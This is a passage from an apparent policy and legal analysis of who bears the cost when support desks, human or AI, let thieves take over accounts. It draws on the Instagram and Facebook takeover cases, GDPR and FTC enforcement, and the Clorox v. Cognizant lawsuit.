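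A contributory negligence defense could weaken a firm's incentive to add safeguards to account recovery. If leaving 2FA off counted as contributory negligence, Meta would owe the Instagram victims almost nothing for having omitted the email comparison. Most users don't know what the law requires of them, and many would leave 2FA off, although the theory predicts that all of them would turn it on to protect their right to compensation. A comparative negligence rule, which divides the loss when both sides were careless, would leave some of the loss with the deployer.

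The worry about careless users is also weaker here than in the theory, which assumes that compensation fully covers the victim's loss. A refund can replace stolen money but can't undo the exposure of messages, so users would still have a reason to protect themselves.

Shavell also warns that the idea of a cheapest cost avoider applies only when either party could prevent the accident alone by taking one definite step. The Instagram case comes close, and the deployer's check was far cheaper than having users turn on 2FA. If 10 million users each spent three minutes doing so, it would take about 250 years of full-time work, although it would also protect them against stolen passwords.

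How well a user's precautions work may also depend on the deployer's. If support can switch off 2FA for anyone with a plausible story, the user gains little by turning it on. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes systems where everyone's efforts add up from systems where the weakest effort determines the result. When efforts add up, Varian recommends putting the whole cost of failure on the party that can prevent it most cheaply. This doesn't work in general when the weakest effort determines the result, because a party that expects full compensation may make no effort, and then nobody else's effort helps. Courts therefore need to set a standard of care in these cases.

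Varian's other main finding is that people do less when they can rely on someone else's effort, and this applies to companies too. Suppose that half the users in the earlier example turn on 2FA and it protects them completely. The deployer's private loss from a breach falls from $2 million to $1 million, so it cuts its spending from $183,000 to $100,000, and the yearly chance of a breach rises from 14 to 20 percent. Total harm falls by 29 percent, when it would have fallen by half if the deployer had kept its spending the same. Users without 2FA are at greater risk than before because the deployer now has less to lose.

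### What breaches cost firms

Some researchers doubt that companies need any more incentive to spend on security. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) summarizes the main evidence, a study by Sasha Romanosky of 12,000 cyber incidents. A typical breach cost the company about $200,000, roughly as much as it spent on information security in a year. Most incidents cost less than 0.4 percent of annual revenue. Romanosky compared this with an estimated 5 percent of revenue lost to fraud and suggested that "maybe the firms are already doing the right thing."

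These are typical costs, but a few breaches cost hundreds of millions of dollars. In an interview about the findings published by NetDiligence (2015), a company that studies cyber insurance claims, the median is described as the better guide to what most firms face, because these very large losses distort the average. The median is reasonable for describing an ordinary firm, but a firm deciding how much to spend should use the average, because its expected loss includes the rare disaster.

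Schneier (2016), in *The Cost of Cyberattacks Is Less than You Might Think*, read the same numbers differently, concluding that it often makes business sense for companies to underspend on security and pay for the breaches. Schneier and Romanosky can both be right about the companies' own interests. They disagree about whether anyone else should be satisfied, which the study can't settle because it counts only what companies paid. RAND's list of costs includes investigations, notices, customer support, credit monitoring and legal action, but not a victim's lost time or a friend's exposed messages. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warns that such externalities may lead firms to invest less than is best for society, even when each acts rationally.

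Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts the median loss at almost $3 million, 15 times the 2008 level. That implies about $200,000 in 2008, close to Romanosky's figure, although the two studies use different data. In the worked example, a deployer expecting to lose $200,000 would buy no safeguards, while one expecting to lose $3 million would spend about $246,000 on them.

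Other recent figures vary widely with the kind of firm and the method of counting:

| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | Average cost of a data breach, worldwide | $4.44 million |
| IBM | Average cost of a data breach, United States | $10.22 million |
| NetDiligence | Claims of $5 million or more, firms with revenue under $2 billion | 66 of 8,936 (0.7%) |
| NetDiligence | Claims of $5 million or more, larger firms | 56 of 235 (24%) |
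| Resilience | Average loss among insured retailers | $2.6 million |

The IBM averages come from a law firm's summary, *Ten Key Insights from IBM's Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (Baker Donelson, 2025). The claims in NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) date from 2020 to 2024. A $5 million claim equals 0.04 percent of the larger firms' average revenue of $12.5 billion, but almost 5 percent of the smaller firms' average of $108 million. A loss that would be serious for a small deployer may be negligible for a company the size of Meta.

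The retail losses are the closest to the support-desk problem. The *2025 Cyber Risk Report* from the insurer Resilience lists the way retailers verify customers over support channels among the weaknesses that attracted extortionists. Cyentia likewise notes that the cost of ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until it pays, has soared. But extortion hurts the company directly, by halting its business or threatening to publish its data, whereas its business carries on when a thief takes over a customer's account. Rising extortion costs are therefore weak evidence of whether deployers bear enough of the cost of takeovers.

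Firms might also lose customers or see their share price fall. RAND includes neither in its list of costs, and its evidence suggests that customers react weakly, since most people surveyed were satisfied with how companies had responded to breaches. A shorter article, also titled *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), explains that customers who know how risky a product is will pay less for a dangerous one, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer even without pressure from the courts. Instagram users had no way to know that the email comparison was missing. Even those who found out may have stayed because their friends and customers were on Instagram. A bank's customers can switch more easily.

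Lawsuits could make up some of the difference, but Shavell notes that people rarely sue when the case would cost more than they lost, even if the firm could have prevented the harm for a hundredth of its value. Most takeover victims lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer. Courts can offset this by raising damages in the cases that reach them. If only one injurer in ten has to pay, damages of ten times the harm would restore the incentive to prevent it.

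On balance, the evidence supports Romanosky's description of how companies behave more than it supports the suggestion that they already do enough. That suggestion holds only if the harm to outsiders is small, and in account takeovers most of the harm falls on outsiders.

### What the deployer saves by automating

A deployer also has to weigh its private loss against what it saves by using an AI agent instead of clerks. Meta gave figures for its assistant's speed and the number of accounts recovered, but not for money saved. Still, a break-even calculation shows that small savings would be enough to offset the loss.

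Suppose clerks apply the strict check from the earlier table and an AI agent applies the lenient one. For every million requests, the agent lets in 1,800 more thieves than the clerks. If the deployer bears $100 of the harm from each takeover, the additional takeovers cost it $180,000, or 18 cents per request. At $1,000 per takeover, the extra cost is $1.80 per request, and at $5,000 it is $9.

A clerk who earns $20 an hour and handles six requests an hour costs more than $3 per request. If the agent costs almost nothing to run, the deployer would automate at either of the two lower figures. At $5,000, it would automate only if it first improved the agent's check. Lockouts would strengthen the case for automation, because the lenient check turns away 79,200 fewer owners. If each takeover does $1,000 of harm and each lockout does $50, automation benefits customers as a group, even though it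 harms the 1,800 whose accounts are stolen.

Shavell (2005) points out that under a negligence rule, a firm that takes enough care doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to limit how much it engages in the risky activity. A deployer whose agent met the standard of care could use it for every account and every kind of request, and leave users to bear the losses from the remaining takeovers. Under strict liability, the deployer would pay for those losses, so it would have to consider whether each use of the agent was worth the risk.

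### Too little money or too little testing

The missing email comparison may not prove that Meta spent too little on security. Under the Gordon–Loeb model, a firm that bears a small part of the loss should cut the least productive safeguards first, and this one was extremely productive. If a check cost $10,000 and eliminated a 40 percent yearly chance of a breach, it would be worth buying for any firm whose own loss from a breach exceeded $25,000, even if the firm ignored everyone else's losses.

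But the company would have to know that the check was missing, and finding out can be expensive. Suppose a deployer's code has 500 places where a check might be missing, and testing each one costs $2,000, or $1 million in total. With a private loss of $2 million and a 40 percent chance of a breach, the deployer expects to lose only $800,000, so full testing isn't worth it to the deployer, even though it would be worth it to society, which expects to lose $8 million. A deployer can therefore test too little because it bears too little of the loss.

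Testing also takes time. Anderson calls it perfectly rational for a company to "ship it on Tuesday" and fix the software in later versions when being first to market brings lasting advantages. Anderson and Moore add that customers tend to reward new features more than careful testing. Drawing on Varian's work, they argue that a software company should employ more testers and fewer but better programmers, because one careless programmer can introduce a flaw, whereas testers' efforts add up.

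Neither cost explains the Instagram failure well. The email comparison was too important to be one obscure check among 500, and testing it would not have delayed the launch. An ordinary mistake is therefore more plausible than a decision to save money. Shavell (2008) lists a firm's imperfect control over its employees among the reasons negligence occurs even under a well-designed rule.

Liability might still have helped. The British banks in Anderson's comparison spent more than the American ones and got worse results, so who pays for a failure may affect how carefully people work as well as how much a firm spends. The type of liability would matter too. A court can easily see that a check was missing, but not how thoroughly a company tested its code or how closely its staff watched for unusual resets. Shavell (2005) argues that negligence rules can't control precautions courts can't observe,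 while strict liability can, because the firm pays for the resulting loss.

Meta took six weeks to notice the account takeovers, and that delay is better evidence about its incentives than the bug itself. Any company can overlook a line of code, but a single mistake is less likely to explain such a long delay.

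## Lawsuits and fines in two Facebook cases

Nobody appears to have sued Meta over the Instagram takeovers, but users have sued it and regulators have fined it over earlier takeovers on Facebook. In *Isgur v. Meta*, people who lost their accounts to hackers are suing because Meta didn't help them get back in. In the other case, a coding flaw in 2018 let strangers log in as other people, which led to an American class action, *Adkins v. Facebook*, and a European fine. The two cases give a rough idea of what the Instagram takeovers could cost Meta.

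### Locked-out users and the $100 claim

On the evening of June 21, 2023, a hacker took over the Facebook account of Sara Isgur of San Diego and changed the password, phone number and email address. Isgur sent Meta a copy of her driver's license, reported the theft through her partner's account, left a phone message at headquarters and wrote a letter, all without success. The hacker used the account to try to defraud her friends. One of them handed over an email address, a phone number and a list of contacts, and grew suspicious only when the hacker asked for a Social Security number. That October, Isgur missed a cousin's memorial service because the news had appeared only on Facebook.

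This account comes from *Class Action Complaint* (Persinger, 2024), which opened the case in a federal court in Northern California. No court has tested its claims. Isgur wants to represent everyone in the country who has lost a personal Facebook account and not regained it since March 2023. Her lawyers estimate that there are hundreds of thousands of such people, if not millions.

The complaint accuses Meta of breach of contract and of violating California's Unfair Competition Law. In its terms of service, Meta says that it works hard to keep its products secure and available, and in its privacy policy it says that it investigates suspicious activity. According to the complaint, Meta broke these promises by leaving hackers in control of the accounts. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Isgur wants a court to order Meta to return the accounts. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they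 have lost money or property, which is hard to show for a free service. The complaint therefore points out that stolen Facebook accounts have a market price, estimated at $45 to $75.

Meta's terms cap what it owes any user at $100 or the amount the user paid in the past twelve months, whichever is greater. Most users pay nothing, so their limit is $100, which is what the complaint demands for each of them. That is little compensation for losing years of photographs and messages, but if everyone is owed the same amount, the court doesn't have to work out what each person lost, which makes a class action easier to run.

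Paying $100 each to 100,000 people would cost Meta $10 million, and paying a million people would cost $100 million. The complaint compares Meta's treatment of users with the money it saved through layoffs. When Meta announced a second round of layoffs in March 2023, it projected that its operating expenses for the year would drop by about $3 billion. Only part of that $3 billion can have come from customer support, but a million payments would equal only about 3 percent of it.

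### Meta's terms and the search for a broken promise

At a hearing in October 2025, Judge William Orrick said he would tentatively deny most of Meta's motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Unlikely to Escape Hacked Facebook Account Class Action* (2025). On January 26, 2026, he instead dismissed all the claims but let the plaintiffs try again. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026) reports that they had failed to identify a promise that Meta had broken. Identifying one was difficult because a company can work hard at security and still lose accounts, and the quoted phrase does not commit it to giving them back.

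Orrick rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service ruled out the suit altogether, a ruling that may matter more in later cases. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Claims Meta illegally failed to help hacked Facebook users given weight* (2026), he disagreed that the terms "definitively preclude" any of the claims. Mealey's *Hacked Facebook Account Plaintiffs Don’t Plead Meta Broke A Promise, Judge Says* (2026) adds that he was willing to infer that the users had suffered an injury, although they hadn't tied it directly to losing access to their data.

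The plaintiffs filed a third amended complaint, which relies on a narrower promise. Facebook users give Meta a license to use what they post, and the terms say they can delete their content at any time. Users can't delete anything while a hacker controls their account. According to *US judge rejects Meta defense on hacked Facebook accounts but dismisses claims* (Swift, 2026), the plaintiffs say Meta wouldn't even let them delete the hijacked accounts, which they argue kept them from ending the license. Meta answered that its terms guarantee neither access to an account nor an unconditional right to delete data, according to MLex's *Meta moves to dismiss third amended complaint in class action* (2026). In June it added that users cannot end the license by deleting content, according to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026).

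On July 15, 2026, Orrick indicated that the claims would probably go forward this time, according to *Claims against Meta over account hacking likely to go forward* (Yuan, 2026). This is weak evidence of how he will rule, because he leaned the same way in October and dismissed the claims three months later. He does not appear to have ruled by early December. A ruling for the plaintiffs would only let them start collecting evidence.

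People who lost money to fraudulent advertisements on Facebook are challenging the $100 cap in another case, *Calise v. Meta*. In September 2025 the judge found the cap unconscionable (too one-sided to enforce), partly because it was so low that nobody would bother to sue. In *Court Fetishizes Facebook’s TOS Statement That It Takes “Appropriate” Content Moderation Actions*, the law professor Eric Goldman criticizes the decision and argues that the case could make Facebook answerable for every scam on its advertising system. Meta is appealing and filed its opening brief in May 2026, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Calise v. Meta* (2026).

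If the cap no longer applies, a shop owner who lost months of sales could sue for the full amount, but a lawsuit would still not be worthwhile for most victims.

The theory in *Isgur* fits the Instagram takeovers badly. The proposed class covers only Facebook accounts, and Meta says it secured the stolen Instagram accounts after discovering the flaw. The Instagram victims would mainly complain that Meta let thieves into their accounts, so the 2018 breach is a closer precedent.

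### Complaints to the attorneys general

The *Isgur* complaint relies heavily on the letter that 41 attorneys general sent Meta in March 2024, *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (National Association of Attorneys General, 2024). According to the letter, New York's attorney general's office received 73 complaints about takeovers on Meta's platforms in 2019 and 783 in 2023. In January 2024 alone it received 128, a pace of more than 1,500 a year. The letter also reports that complaints rose from 2022 to 2023 by 740 percent in Vermont, 330 percent in North Carolina, 270 percent in Pennsylvania and 256 percent in Illinois. It gives no underlying numbers for those four states, and in a state as small as Vermont a few dozen complaints could produce such a jump.

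The attorneys general didn't say what the complaints cost their offices, but the amount was probably modest. If every state had received complaints at New York's 2023 rate, the national total would have been about 13,000. If each complaint took two hours of staff time at $60 an hour, both guesses, handling them would have cost $1.6 million a year. Taxpayers paid for this work, and Meta had no reason to consider the expense when deciding how many support staff to keep.

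The letter also describes losses beyond the account itself. Thieves charged thousands of dollars to credit cards stored on Facebook. Some bought advertisements that broke Meta's rules, and Meta then banned the victim's account. One business owner got back the $500 a hacker had charged but could no longer reach customers online. The attorneys general noted that complaints rose around the time Meta laid off 11,000 people in late 2022, but said they weren't certain the two were connected.

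### The 2018 breach in an American court

Facebook uses access tokens, which are codes that identify a user and what that user may see. In July 2017 it added a new video uploader. A separate feature called "View As" let people see their own page as someone else would see it. When a user combined the two with a tool for posting birthday greetings, the uploader produced a token that gave full access to the account of the person whose view was being simulated. An attacker could then use that account to get into others the same way.

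Attackers automated this and reached about 29 million accounts between September 14 and 28, 2018, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)*. Facebook's security staff noticed an unusual rise in video uploads and removed the feature soon afterward. As on Instagram in 2026, the attackers didn't need to steal a password or trick the account holder. But Facebook caught them within two weeks, while Instagram took six, perhaps because millions of break-ins are easier to notice than thousands.

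American users sued Facebook, and the court first had to decide whether they had standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused. Two plaintiffs remained by June 2019, when Judge William Alsup ruled on Facebook's motion to dismiss. According to the legal research service Midpage, he found that William Bass lacked standing because nothing plausibly connected him to the breach, but that Stephen Adkins had standing because the stolen data increased his risk of identity theft and he had spent time dealing with the consequences, including phishing messages.

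The Supreme Court has since weakened the first of those grounds by holding in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm alone cannot support a claim for damages. The Instagram victims should have less trouble than Adkins, since many lost control of their accounts and all had to spend time securing them.

Alsup then dismissed most of the claims. He held that the clause in Facebook's terms limiting its liability barred the contract claims, though Adkins could try again by arguing that the clause was unconscionable. The claim under the Unfair Competition Law failed because Adkins had lost no money or property.

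Alsup let the negligence claim proceed. Courts often refuse to award damages for purely financial losses in negligence cases, but he treated lost time as a different kind of harm. He also found that Facebook owed its users a duty of care. PYMNTS's *The Data Breach Case Against Facebook Is Moving Forward* quotes his reasoning, taken from an earlier decision, that finding no duty "would create perverse incentives" for companies that profit from personal data to ignore known risks. This reasoning is close to the economists' argument for liability, and a negligence claim over the missing email comparison on Instagram could rely on it.

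Although that argument succeeded, Alsup later in 2019 refused to certify a class seeking damages and allowed only one seeking better security. Lost time varies from person to person, which makes it a poor basis for a class action, and an individual claim for a few hours isn't worth bringing. Class members received no money under the settlement that followed, but Facebook agreed to maintain a set of security measures for five years and have an outside firm assess them every year.

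The settlement may have helped users by making later breaches less likely. But a company that expects a similar outcome has little reason to invest in security before a breach, because the main penalty is having to make that investment afterward.

### The Irish regulator's fine

Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads enforcement against Meta under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, because Meta's European business is based in Dublin. In December 2024, more than six years after the breach, the commission fined Meta €251 million. The fine is the ninth largest of the 3,059 listed by the GDPR Enforcement Tracker.

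Article 5 of the GDPR sets out the general principle that companies must keep personal data secure. Article 25 requires them to design their systems with data protection in mind and, by default, to use only the data necessary for each purpose. Article 32 requires safeguards that suit the risk, given the available technology and its cost, so it resembles negligence more than strict liability.

The commission based almost the whole fine on Article 25. It imposed €130 million because Meta had not designed the system to withstand attack and €110 million because the tokens gave much more access than their purpose required. The remaining €11 million was for an incomplete breach notification and poor records.

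Under this reasoning, Meta would gain little by saying that its Instagram support tool "functioned as intended" while separate code failed. The features behind the 2018 breach were also harmless separately, but the commission judged the design as a whole. A tool that can send a reset link to any address unless a single check stops it would be open to the same criticism.

The fine was less than €9 for each of the 29 million accounts, or about €84 for each of the 3 million in Europe. According to the *Isgur* complaint, Meta's revenue averaged $40.60 per user in 2023, so the fine per account worldwide was less than three months' revenue from an average user.

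Meta has challenged the fine in court and may not have paid any of it, since the regulator can't collect a fine while an appeal is under way. The appeal was still pending in October 2025, according to *Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd v Data Protection Commissioner* (Cahill, 2025), a ruling in another of the nine appeals brought by Meta or its related companies. The Irish Examiner's *Meta takes Ireland's data watchdog to court over fine for breach* reports that by late 2024 companies had paid only €19.9 million, or 0.6 percent, of the €3.26 billion in fines the regulator had issued since 2020.

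In a case brought by LinkedIn, the Irish High Court has since held that companies can use the main appeal procedure to contest a fine but not the finding that they broke the law (Irish Legal News' *Court determines preliminary issues in LinkedIn appeal of 2024 DPC decision*). The decision probably weakens Meta's appeals, which raise the same legal questions.

Delay makes a fine cheaper. If a company can earn 8 percent a year on its money, a fine paid eight years after a breach costs it 54 percent as much as the same fine paid immediately, unless the state charges interest. The managers who approved the product may also have left by then.

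### Compensation for European users

A GDPR fine goes to the state. Article 82 gives victims a separate right to compensation, including for distress and other non-financial harm. The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted this right fairly generously.

In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the court held that breaking the GDPR doesn't entitle anyone to money unless it causes damage, though the damage need not be serious. Later that year, in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*, a case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, it ruled that fear that stolen data will be misused can count as damage if the fear is well founded. The agency also had to prove that its security had been adequate, so a European victim of a faulty account recovery procedure wouldn't have to prove which check was missing.

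The fear must have some basis. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), a shop employee mistakenly gave one customer's paperwork to another and recovered it about half an hour later. The court said that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse was not enough. The same year, in another Bulgarian case about personal data published in a company register, the court held that even a brief loss of control over data can qualify, without proof of further consequences.

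Compensation can be small. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a Facebook user whose details were in a huge set of data that outsiders had collected from the site. The court agreed that loss of control was damage in itself and suggested about €100 as compensation. The Irish regulator had fined Meta €265 million over the same data, according to The Irish Times' *Meta asks High Court to overturn wholly disproportionate 91 million fine* (2025).

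An Instagram victim in Europe would have a stronger claim than the German user, because a thief controlled the whole account, including the private messages. The victim would not have to prove a financial loss, the requirement that defeated Adkins's claim under California's Unfair Competition Law. But few people will go to court for a few hundred euros, so total damages depend on whether consumer groups or law firms combine many victims' claims.

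### A European fine for the Instagram takeovers

Meta hasn't said how many of the stolen Instagram accounts belonged to Europeans. If about 7,000 of the 20,225 victims were American, as the state filings suggest, at most about 13,000 were European. The number may be far lower, because it is unclear whether Meta had extended login help to Europe by then. If no Europeans were affected, the GDPR would probably not apply.

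One way to estimate a fine is to scale down the fine in the 2018 case, where the design-related part came to €80 per European account. At that rate, 13,000 accounts would cost Meta about €1 million. However, regulators don't set fines per account. The limit is 2 percent of worldwide annual revenue for breaches of Articles 25 and 32, and 4 percent for breaches of Article 5. Meta's revenue was about $201 billion in 2025, so the limits would be roughly $4 billion and $8 billion. Under European guidelines, the starting point for a fine can be as high as a tenth of the limit, even for a minor violation.

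A more useful upper benchmark is the €91 million fine that the Irish regulator imposed on Meta in 2024 for storing passwords in readable form on its internal systems. The regulator found no sign that outsiders had obtained the passwords, whereas thieves did take over the Instagram accounts. But the passwords belonged to many millions of people, so a fine for at most 13,000 stolen accounts would probably be well below that.

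### The FTC's order against Facebook

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it treats poor data security as one of them. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm, consumers could not reasonably avoid that harm, and the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. Meta could argue that the Instagram victims could have avoided the harm by turning on two-factor authentication. The FTC could reply that the victims had no way of knowing the email check was missing. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offense, though, and since a 2021 Supreme Court decision it has had trouble recovering money for victims.

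In 2019 Facebook, now Meta, agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier FTC privacy order and accepted a new 20-year order that also covers Instagram. The new order requires Meta to maintain a comprehensive data security program, conduct a privacy review of each new or changed product before launch, and document its decisions. The FTC could therefore demand the review for the Instagram support tool and learn whether anyone considered what would happen if a stranger requested a reset link.

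Each violation of the order carries a penalty of up to $53,088, at the rate set in 2025, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. If each of the 20,225 accounts is a violation, the maximum is $1.07 billion. The law counts each day of a continuing failure as a violation, so 44 days would carry a maximum of about $2.3 million.

The higher figure is unlikely. Twitter paid $150 million in 2022 for breaking a similar order in a case that involved more than 140 million users. The FTC would also have to show that Meta's whole security program was inadequate. The slow detection of the thefts, or a privacy review that ignored the risk, would be better evidence of that than the bug.

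### Whether California's law covers a password reset

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets victims of some data breaches collect $107 to $799 per person per incident, as adjusted for inflation in 2025, without proving what they lost. This avoids the problem of individual damages that hurt the plaintiffs in *Adkins*. The act also voids any contract that limits these rights, so the $100 cap in Meta's terms would not apply.

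To qualify, victims must show that a company's failure to maintain reasonable security led to the theft or disclosure of certain kinds of data. One kind is a person's name plus a sensitive item such as a Social Security number, a bank account number with its access code, or medical information. Meta's notice lists no data of this kind. The other kind is an email address plus a password or security answer that opens the account.

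A victim could argue that the Instagram thieves obtained that, an email address and a working password, but a court would probably reject the claim. The thieves supplied the address and chose the password themselves, and the owner's old password stayed secret, so it is hard to say that anyone stole or disclosed it. It is odd that a company would be liable for leaking a customer's password but not for letting a thief replace it, since the customer is locked out either way.

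Victims could also base a claim on their private messages, where some will have discussed a medical diagnosis or sent a photograph of a driver's license. They would have to show that the thief took this information, and Meta says it doesn't know what the thieves looked at. Each victim's messages would also be different, which again raises the problem of individual proof.

Even if the law did apply, the sums would be small. Only Californians can use it. If the rate of victims in Maine and Nebraska holds in California, about 770 Californians were affected, and they would receive between $82,000 and $615,000 in total. If all 7,000 or so American victims lived in California, the maximum would be $5.6 million. California's regulators have broader authority, because the duty they enforce covers personal information in general. They can seek up to $2,663 for each unintentional violation, or about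 $2 million for 770 people.

### Legal exposure compared with revenue and harm

The table assumes that each claim succeeds, which is far from certain. It converts euros at $1.15 and caps contract damages at $100, as Facebook's terms do.

| Claim | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR fine | $1.2 million (€80 for each of 13,000 accounts) | $105 million (same as the passwords fine) |
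| Compensation under Article 82 | $150,000 (a tenth of 13,000 victims, €100 each) | $15 million (all 13,000, €1,000 each) |
| FTC penalty | $2.3 million (one violation per day) | $1.07 billion (one per account) |
| California damages for victims | $82,000 (770 people, $107 each) | $5.6 million (7,000 people, $799 each) |
| California regulators' penalty | $2.1 million (770 violations) | $18.6 million (7,000 violations) |
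| Contract damages | $70,000 (a tenth of 7,000 victims, $100 each) | $700,000 (all 7,000) |
| Total | $5.9 million | $1.2 billion |

At its 2025 revenue, Meta takes in the low total in about 15 minutes and the high total in a little over two days (0.6 percent of a year's revenue). The FTC penalty makes up almost nine-tenths of the high total.

To judge Meta's incentives, it is better to compare the totals with the harm than with Meta's revenue, which only shows that it could afford to pay. At the previous section's guess of $1,000 per victim, the harm is about $20 million. The low total covers less than a third of that, even if every claim succeeds. The three kinds of private claim could together reach $21 million, but only if every victim sued and won the largest amount. Most would not sue, and the California claim would probably fail.

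If Meta expected a one-in-five chance of a $105 million European fine, its expected cost would equal the entire estimated harm. With the maximum FTC penalty, a one-in-fifty chance would be enough. Occasional large fines can therefore give a company as much reason to be careful as regular compensation would, if it considers them likely and expects to pay them soon. Meta has reason to doubt both, because the Irish regulator took six years to act and has collected almost nothing while appeals continue.

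State governments can also impose much larger costs when they act together. In 2026 a federal judge approved Meta's $17.1 billion settlement with 29 states over harm to young users, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The settlement is about 8.5 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue and 14 times the high estimate for the Instagram takeovers. When 41 attorneys general complained about account takeovers in 2024, they sent a letter rather than filing a lawsuit.

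## Clorox v. Cognizant and the contracts of support suppliers

Unlike the Facebook plaintiffs, Clorox, the American maker of bleach and other household goods, can afford lawyers, has losses that appear in its financial accounts, and had a detailed contract with Cognizant, the company that ran its help desk. In July 2025 it sued Cognizant in a California court over a 2023 cyberattack. The stolen accounts belonged to Clorox's employees rather than its customers, and human clerks gave them away. But a company that deploys an AI support agent could have the same dispute with the agent's supplier about who should pay.

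### The calls of August 11, 2023

According to the complaint, as summarized in The Record's *Clorox lawsuit says help-desk contractors handed over passwords in 2023 cyberattack*, someone phoned the help desk, posed as an employee and asked for a new password for Okta, a login service. The clerk asked the caller to connect to Clorox's private network first. The caller had no password for that either, so the clerk reset both. In response to further requests that day, clerks twice reset the employee's 2FA for Microsoft, reset the Okta login again and changed the phone number that received security codes. The clerks never checked who was calling. The intruder then used the same trick to take over the account of someone in IT security, which gave access to much more of the network.

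Clorox's rules required clerks to use a verification tool called MyID. If it was unavailable, they were supposed to ask for the employee's username and manager's name. After a reset, they had to email the employee and the manager. The fallback questions were weak, since a thief can often find a manager's name online. The emails might have been more useful, because the real employee could have raised the alarm.

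Clorox says it discovered the intrusion within three hours. By then the attackers had disabled security tools and copied sensitive files, according to TechRadar's *Clorox sues Cognizant for "giving away" passwords which led to major breach*. Clorox had to shut down its systems, pause manufacturing and process orders by hand. It puts its total loss at $380 million and also wants punitive damages. Only $49 million of the loss went to repairs and other direct costs, and most of the rest is lost business. Clorox reported the $49 million to financial regulators for the last six months of 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Clorox Sues IT Service Provider Cognizant for Causing 2023 Cyber-Attack*.

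Insurers have paid Clorox $100 million. Clorox's *Delivers Q4 results in line with expectations while advancing strategic investments* lists the absence of another such payment among the reasons the company's earnings per share fell from $6.52 to $4.81 in the following fiscal year.

Cognizant told Cybersecurity Dive that Clorox had hired it for "a narrow scope of help desk services," that it had performed them reasonably, and that it did not manage Clorox's cybersecurity. It called Clorox's defenses "inept." This reply is partly persuasive, because a stolen employee password should not be enough to stop a manufacturer's production and, if Cognizant has described its role accurately, Clorox was responsible for the network's design.

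Clorox could also have tested the help desk. It sent Cognizant new reset procedures in early 2023, and Cognizant said it had put them into practice. SecurityInfoWatch's *Clorox Lawsuit Underscores the Legal Risks in Cybersecurity Outsourcing* (2025) asks whether Clorox had any way to verify this. Clorox's service desk manager met Cognizant's managers every week, according to the complaint. A better check would have been for a Clorox employee to phone the desk and claim to be locked out. That test would have cost almost nothing, as would requesting an Instagram reset link to the wrong address.

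### The limits in the 2013 contract

Clorox and Cognizant's 2013 services agreement capped the damages either could claim and waived consequential damages, which are indirect losses and often include lost sales. But Hunton's *Can You Bypass a Liability Cap?* explains that the agreement made exceptions for gross negligence and for duties concerning data. If neither exception applies and the court treats the lost sales as consequential damages, Clorox can recover little more than the $49 million, or 13 percent of its claim. The cap might reduce that further, but its size isn't public.

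Most of the money therefore depends on how careless the clerks were. California courts define gross negligence as a lack of even scant care or an extreme departure from what a reasonable person would do. A clerk who asked two verification questions and accepted a doubtful answer might have been merely negligent, but asking no questions on call after call comes much closer to gross negligence.

Clorox sued Cognizant for breach of contract, breach of the duty of good faith, gross negligence and intentional misrepresentation. In March 2026 the judge dismissed the misrepresentation claim and kept most of the others, according to *Cognizant Must Face Clorox's $380M Suit Over Login Sharing* (Atkins, 2026). Hunton, a law firm apparently describing the same ruling, says the judge refused to strike the $380 million damages claim and treated password and 2FA resets as critical security functions rather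 than minor office tasks.

Losing the misrepresentation claim may limit what Clorox can recover. As Steptoe's *California Supreme Court holds contractual limitation of liability provisions cannot limit damages* explains, no contract in the state can cap damages for willful injury. Proving a deliberate lie would have been Clorox's best way to invoke that rule. Without that claim, Clorox has to rely mainly on the exceptions in its own contract.

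The gross negligence exception can raise the value of a settlement even if Clorox would probably fail to prove it in court. Suppose, hypothetically, that the cap is $20 million and Clorox has a 30 percent chance of proving gross negligence and winning the full $380 million, and otherwise recovers the cap. Its claim is then worth about $128 million on average, more than six times the cap. Hunton also expects the exception to affect a settlement more than the final ruling on the cap.

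Cognizant doesn't seem very worried about the Clorox case. Its *Form 10Q Q1 2026* (2026), a quarterly report to investors completed about a month after the ruling, describes several lawsuits in its note on legal disputes that could seriously affect the company's finances if it lost. The Clorox case isn't among them, and Cognizant says it doesn't expect its other disputes to have a material effect. Yet $380 million would be 57 percent of its $662 million profit for that quarter. Cognizant must expect to win, settle for much less, or have insurance cover most of the bill.

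According to the same note, Cognizant tries to limit its liability by contract but can't be sure the limits will hold. It keeps much of the risk through insurance deductibles. It has also promised some clients to cover claims that outsiders bring against them, including claims arising from Cognizant's gross negligence. The company, which has about 357,600 employees, has never made a material payment under those promises.

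No later ruling in the Clorox case appears to have been reported by early December 2026, more than three years after the attack.

### What AI suppliers promise

Cognizant tells investors that it increasingly uses AI in its client services and that AI may reduce demand for some of its existing work. A company that replaces its outsourced clerks with an AI support agent will usually sign a software contract, in which the supplier promises less than Cognizant seems to have promised in the 2013 agreement.

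Salesforce and Zendesk both sell AI support agents. Their 2025 standard terms capped each company's liability to a customer at what the customer had paid it in the preceding twelve months, with some exceptions. Both also excluded lost profits. OpenAI, whose models other companies use to build support agents, had a similar twelve-month cap for business customers.

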